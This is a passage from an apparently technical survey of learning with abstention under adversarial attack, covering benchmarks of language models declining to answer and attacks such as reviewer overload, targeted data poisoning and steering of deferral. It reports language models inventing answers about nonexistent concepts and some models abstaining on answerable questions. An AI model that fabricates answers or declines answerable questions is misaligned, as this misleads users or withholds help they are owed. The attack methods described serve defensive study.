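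Correct labels are scarce because analysts can review only a small fraction of new apps. Antivirus verdicts are more plentiful but can change later. Analysts also tend to label the inputs on which a filter was unsure. *DRMD* (2025) introduced a classifier that can reject each app as it arrives and uses the rejected apps for retraining. This is the reverse of censored feedback, where labels appear only after answers. A potential-based learner that updates only after mistakes would learn nothing from such labels, because it would never find out which of its answers were wrong.

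Spam filters get more labels because users mark messages, but a spammer with an account can mark them too. Both kinds of filter can abstain reasonably safely by quarantining an item, though someone has to pay for reviewing the quarantined items.

Content moderation has similar problems with labels and abstention. The correct labels also change whenever a platform rewrites its rules, and ordinary posts change with the news. When reviewers disagree about a post, it may have no single correct label. Abstaining means holding back the post, which is safer than publishing something dangerous but can silence a harmless user for hours.

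### Question answering by language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and had instructions to answer only if they were confident. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no points for abstaining.

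An abstention scores one point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores two points less. The penalty for abstaining is therefore fixed at half the penalty for a mistake, so a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

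Scores have risen sharply since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. The other 9% are partly correct or unanswered. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get fully right. Artificial Analysis reports this rate as 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

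A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show whether a model also abstains on questions it could have answered. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to the injection model because it uses both invented and real concepts. When asked what an invented concept meant, the six main models tested made up an answer 33.4% of the time on average. When asked whether the concept existed, they were wrong 16.2% of the time. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In the injection model, such a learner would make fewer mistakes but have more abstentions that count against it.

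Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped.

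Chatbots meet few of the conditions. Users rarely send back the correct answer, and the questions they ask change with events. Some correct answers change too, so a fixed rule can't give them all. But abstaining is usually safe, especially if the user can look up the answer elsewhere, and abstaining on an attacker's question wastes little besides computing time.

### When does abstaining beat always answering?

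With finite precision, we can compare the mistake bound for a learner that never abstains to the bounds for learners that can abstain. We use linear rules in ten dimensions, which have VC dimension 11, as an example.

Suppose each input has ten coordinates of 32 bits, so there are $2^{320}$ possible inputs. Sauer's lemma implies that a class of VC dimension 11 can label $N$ inputs in at most about $N^{11}/11!$ ways, which is about $2^{3495}$ here. A mistake tree of depth $k$ needs $2^k$ different labelling rules, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 3,494. If the target's 11 coefficients also have 32 bits each, majority voting makes at most 352 mistakes.

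The following figures are calculations from worst-case bounds for a million rounds, not measurements:

| Learner | What the bound assumes | Total errors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 32-bit coefficients | 352 |
| Abstains, using the potential | known clean distribution | 530 |
| Always answers | 32-bit inputs, any coefficients | 3,494 |
| Abstains, using the weighted history | unknown distribution, oblivious attacker | about 45,000 |

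When the clean distribution is unknown, always answering has a much better error bound. This bound also holds against adaptive attackers and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The weighted-history learner's bound is below 3,494 only in runs of up to about 10,000 rounds, and even then it allows errors in about a third of the rounds.

If the learner knows the clean distribution, the potential-based method's total is below the bound of 3,494 but not below the bound of 352. Lowering the method's cut-off from 3/4 to 0.6 would reduce its total to about 302, making the two approaches roughly level. Neither is practical if the learner has to check hypotheses or shattered sets one by one.

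Abstaining is more useful when mistakes are much worse than unnecessary abstentions. Suppose a mistake counts 100 times as much as a charged abstention. With a known distribution and $\beta = 500$, the potential-based learner makes at most 237 mistakes and 4,000 expected charged abstentions, for a weighted total of at most 27,700. The corresponding limits for always answering are 35,200 with 32-bit coefficients and 349,400 with any coefficients. With an unknown distribution, abstaining still has a worse guarantee than always answering with 32-bit coefficients, which makes at most 352 mistakes. If the weighted-history learner were limited to about 350 mistakes, its bound on charged abstentions would be about 553,000.

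These comparisons leave out how good the fallback is. In an earlier analysis by Leibig and colleagues, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, having radiologists read the mammograms the AI was unsure about worked better than using either the AI or the radiologists alone. Deferring helped because the radiologists could do better than the AI on those mammograms.

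## What can an attacker still do to a system that abstains?

An attacker can flood a system's reviewers or make the system get one chosen person's case wrong, even while the system meets every bound on its total errors. The total doesn't count the extra reviews, and it counts the chosen person's case as a single error. An attacker can also alter real inputs or plant false labels, which the theory doesn't cover.

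### Overloading the reviewers

Because abstaining on an injected input is never an error, the guarantees don't limit how often an attacker can make the learner abstain. For thresholds on a continuous line, the gap under the disagreement rule never closes, so the attacker can cause an abstention in every round it injects. Forcing abstentions is even easier if the learner updates only after mistakes, because its version space stays the same when it abstains and the attacker can keep sending the same input.

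Suppose a platform receives 100,000 ordinary posts a day, its filter abstains on 1,000 of them, and its reviewers can check 2,000. An attacker then sends another 9,000 posts a day on which the filter also abstains, so the reviewers receive 10,000 a day. If they pick at random, they reach only about 200 of the 1,000 ordinary posts. If they work in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 8,000 a day, and after ten days a new post waits 40 days. The filter has made no mistakes and still has 1,000 charged abstentions a day.

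*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrated overload on image classifiers with a certifier, a program that lets an answer through only if it can prove that small changes to the input wouldn't change the answer. Tampering with the training data made the certifier abstain consistently. The paper concludes that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load and calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force an abstention.

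For thresholds on a continuous line, no learner can guarantee a useful limit on its abstentions and also make few mistakes. Against the midpoint attack with a random target, each answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. A learner that abstains at most 100,000 times in a million rounds therefore makes at least 450,000 mistakes on average.

The platform's operator sees 10,000 abstentions a day and can't tell how many were on ordinary posts. The reviewers' verdicts don't reveal this, because an attacker's post can be harmless too. Auditors have to trace where the posts came from, for example by checking the accounts' history. If they traced a random 400 and found 40 ordinary posts, they could estimate that 1,000 abstentions a day, give or take about 300, were on ordinary posts and so count against the system.

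### Harming one chosen person

An attacker may care about a single case, such as a rival's loan application. Suppose the true threshold is 0.6, the rival's input will be 0.45, and the potential-based learner has seen nothing yet. Its cut-off is 0.5, so it would correctly answer 0. If the attacker first injects 0.6, whose correct label is 1, the cut-off moves to 0.3 and the learner wrongly answers 1 for the rival. The learner has made one mistake, well within its limit of 22 for a million rounds.

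Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied this goal for learners that cannot abstain. The attacker knows one person's test input and the training set, to which it may add any number of correctly labelled examples. They measured the share of ordinary test inputs that an attacker could turn into errors in this way. This measure allows a separate attack on each person, unlike a total error count, which averages over everyone.

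Two learners can fit the same data and differ greatly on this measure. Suppose each learner predicts 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, and every correct label is 0. One learner predicts 1 inside the widest gap between the inputs it has seen. With 99 uniform training inputs, that gap covers about 5% of the line on average, so the ordinary error rate is about 5%. But an attacker can cause an error on any new input by adding inputs labelled 0 to the other gaps until the gap containing the input it is targeting is the widest. A learner that predicts the shortest interval containing every 1 makes no errors here, however many inputs labelled 0 the attacker adds.

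Blum and colleagues proved that no learner of linear rules in two or more dimensions is safe. Their proof is easiest to picture on a sphere, which the true boundary cuts in a circle. All the training inputs lie on that circle and have label 1. To attack one input on it, the attacker adds points with label 0 from a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at that input. Two linear rules fit all these labels, but one gives the chosen input label 1 and the other gives it label 0. The set-up is symmetrical, so any learner that answers is wrong half the time. A separate construction proves the theorem for half-planes.

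A learner following the disagreement rule would abstain on the chosen input. The applicant would then get a delay instead of a wrong answer, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to hold up one application.

Blum and colleagues also found conditions under which a learner that always answers can be protected. If ordinary inputs stay a minimum distance from the boundary, the learner can safely learn linear rules, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

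The other condition is a limit of $t$ on the number of added examples. The learner splits its data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. With $t = 10$ there are 101 blocks, and the attacker can affect at most ten. The vote is wrong only if at least 51 classifiers are wrong, so at least 41 must be wrong without the attacker's interference. That rarely happens if each block is large enough to train a good classifier. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $dt$, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no method can use much less.

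### Extra correct data that lowers accuracy

An attacker can also try to make the finished classifier worse for everyone, instead of aiming at one person. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), an attacker sees $n$ clean examples and adds correctly labelled ones. The learner receives the shuffled mixture and must label a fresh clean input. It is scored only on its error rate on that input, so it never has to predict labels for the attacker's inputs, and early mistakes don't matter.

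Without an attacker, the best learners achieve an error rate of order $d/n$. One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, relies on the new input being equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ inputs. However large $n$ is, an attacker who adds $n$ examples can raise the algorithm's error rate to 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1. This is the same weakness that let repeated copies defeat the weighted-history learner. If the attacker must choose its examples without seeing the clean ones, the algorithm achieves the optimal rate again.

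Three other optimal learners take majority votes over large parts of the data. A constant number of added examples can raise their error rate to order $d\log(n/d)/n$. For $d = 10$ and 10,000 clean examples, the rate can rise from 0.1% to about 0.7%, ignoring constants.

The simplest method, picking any rule that fits all the labels, does no worse than that. Its error rate stays of order $d\log(n/d)/n$ however many examples the attacker adds, because correct labels never contradict the target. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner can do better against this attacker. Edelman and Goel point out that fitting the labels isn't enough in the injection model, where mistakes on the attacker's inputs count too.

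### Altering a real input

Someone who subtly edits a real photograph violates the injection model's assumption that an attacker can't change a clean input. Treating the edited photograph as injected would remove the penalty for abstaining on it, although the person who sent it may still need an answer.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) analyses when abstaining helps against such edits. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and a tiny edit to the image can move those features a long way. In the paper's model, the attacker can move the features any distance, but only in a random direction, and the correct label stays the same.

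An attacker often succeeds against a classifier that never abstains. Such a classifier must assign a label to every point in feature space, so at least one label covers no more than half of a very large ball. For almost every input with that label, moving far enough in a random direction reaches a point with a different label with probability close to 1/2 or higher.

A simple rule that can work is to give the label of the nearest training example if it lies within a distance $\tau$, and otherwise abstain. To cause an error, the attacker must move the input to within $\tau$ of an example with a different label, and a random line in a space of many dimensions is very unlikely to pass that close. With 512 features, halving $\tau$ divides the bound on the attacker's chance of success by $2^{511}$. The proof assumes that differently labelled examples are far apart compared with $\tau$. For abstentions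 on ordinary images to be rare too, those images must form tight clusters that the training set covers.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A standard linear classifier on the features misclassified 5.6% of unaltered images and every attacked image. With one setting of the abstaining rule, the attack caused errors on 2.8% of images, and the classifier abstained on 10.6% of unaltered ones. With another setting, the attack caused errors on 4.8%, and the classifier abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images. The attack moved the features directly, in random directions, so the results don't show how well the rule would work against someone who edits actual images and can choose the direction.

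Some loss of performance on unaltered inputs may be unavoidable. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for a two-label problem, increasing robustness to altered inputs worsens performance on unaltered ones, whatever rule decides when to abstain.

### Steering the decision to defer

An attacker can also edit an input to change who handles it. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that send each input either to a model or to one of several experts. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the study simulated three experts, each right 94% of the time on its own categories, with the third covering only a few. The attacks made small edits to an image that changed who received it without changing the answer that the model or any expert would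 give.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Standard system | System trained to resist |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Any wrong assignment | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steered to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

This attack alters real inputs and also undermines the assumption that the fallback is safe, since deferring to the wrong expert can be worse than answering. Attackers can also have a commercial motive. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per case and gains when an accomplice steers more cases to them.

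The operator itself may be dishonest. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that a lender could train its model to give low-confidence predictions for a chosen group, then send those applicants through a slow review. They tested this on people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60%, although its predictions were correct for 94% of them. Overall accuracy stayed at about 91.7%, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the manipulation. Such a lender deliberately creates charged abstentions, which the theory assumes the learner tries to keep low.

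The manipulation does leave a trace, because it raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure this gap on a reference set, with a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the deployed model. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model and about 333 seconds for a large image model, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes and 39 days, respectively. The audit becomes unreliable if the reference set contains too few people from the affected group, and a large gap can also have innocent causes.

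### Planting false labels

If a learner permanently discards every rule that disagrees with a label, a single false label can make it discard the correct rule. Ordinary training minimizes loss over all the data, so it usually tolerates some false labels. But an attacker may need only a few to change one chosen answer.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, estimated how many training labels an attacker must change to make a linear classifier get a chosen test case wrong. The attacker can change only training labels, and the classifiers never abstain. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so they computed lower and upper limits for each test case. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for telling handwritten 4s from 0s, to about 31%, for loan applications. In one case,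 changing two labels was enough for some linear rule to fit the data and read a 0 as a 4.

Even if such a rule exists, training may not produce it. When Gupta and colleagues retrained classifiers on the changed labels, the chosen answer changed in about 17% of the digit cases and 93% of the loan cases. The lower limits were mostly close to zero, so the true minimum could be far smaller than the upper limit. These attacks violate the assumption that labels are correct.

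### Defences and the evidence for them

| Defence | Protects against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reviews per account | overload | no proof or measurement |
| Tracing a random sample of abstentions | hidden charged abstentions | standard sampling statistics, if tracing is reliable |
| Checking confidence against accuracy | an operator who targets a group | measured by Rabanser and colleagues |
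| A vetted sample of ordinary inputs | a history distorted by injections | proved by Yu and Blanchard, for very large samples |
| Voting over separate blocks of data | up to $t$ added examples | proved by Blum and colleagues |
| Abstaining far from known examples | altered inputs | proved and measured by Balcan and colleagues, for random directions |
| Training on altered inputs | altered inputs | measured by Montreuil and colleagues |
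| Protecting labels from tampering | false labels | assumed in most proofs, not tested |

Rate limits make a flood harder but still possible. If each account can send at most five posts a day to the reviewers, the attacker in the example needs 1,800 accounts to send 9,000 in a day. The system can hold back posts above the limit, but this may delay a harmless user who posts a lot. Limits on what each account can add to the training data also make the bound $t$ for block voting more plausible.

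The argument for block voting doesn't assume that the added labels are correct, so it also covers up to $t$ false labels. The drawback is smaller training sets. Protecting the 1,404 training digits against two false labels would take 21 blocks of about 66 examples each.

Newer defences are more specialised. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains an abstaining classifier to give similar evidence for an image and an altered copy of it, aiming to reduce errors at a fixed rate of answering. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels instead of one. It proves that an attack that meets its definition of effective leaves two such sets with no label in common, which rarely happens otherwise.

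Protecting labels can weaken the defence against overload, because both need the same reviewers' time. If two reviewers had to check every post independently, the team in the example could handle only 1,000 posts a day. That would just cover the ordinary posts on which the filter abstains, leaving no capacity for an attacker's posts.
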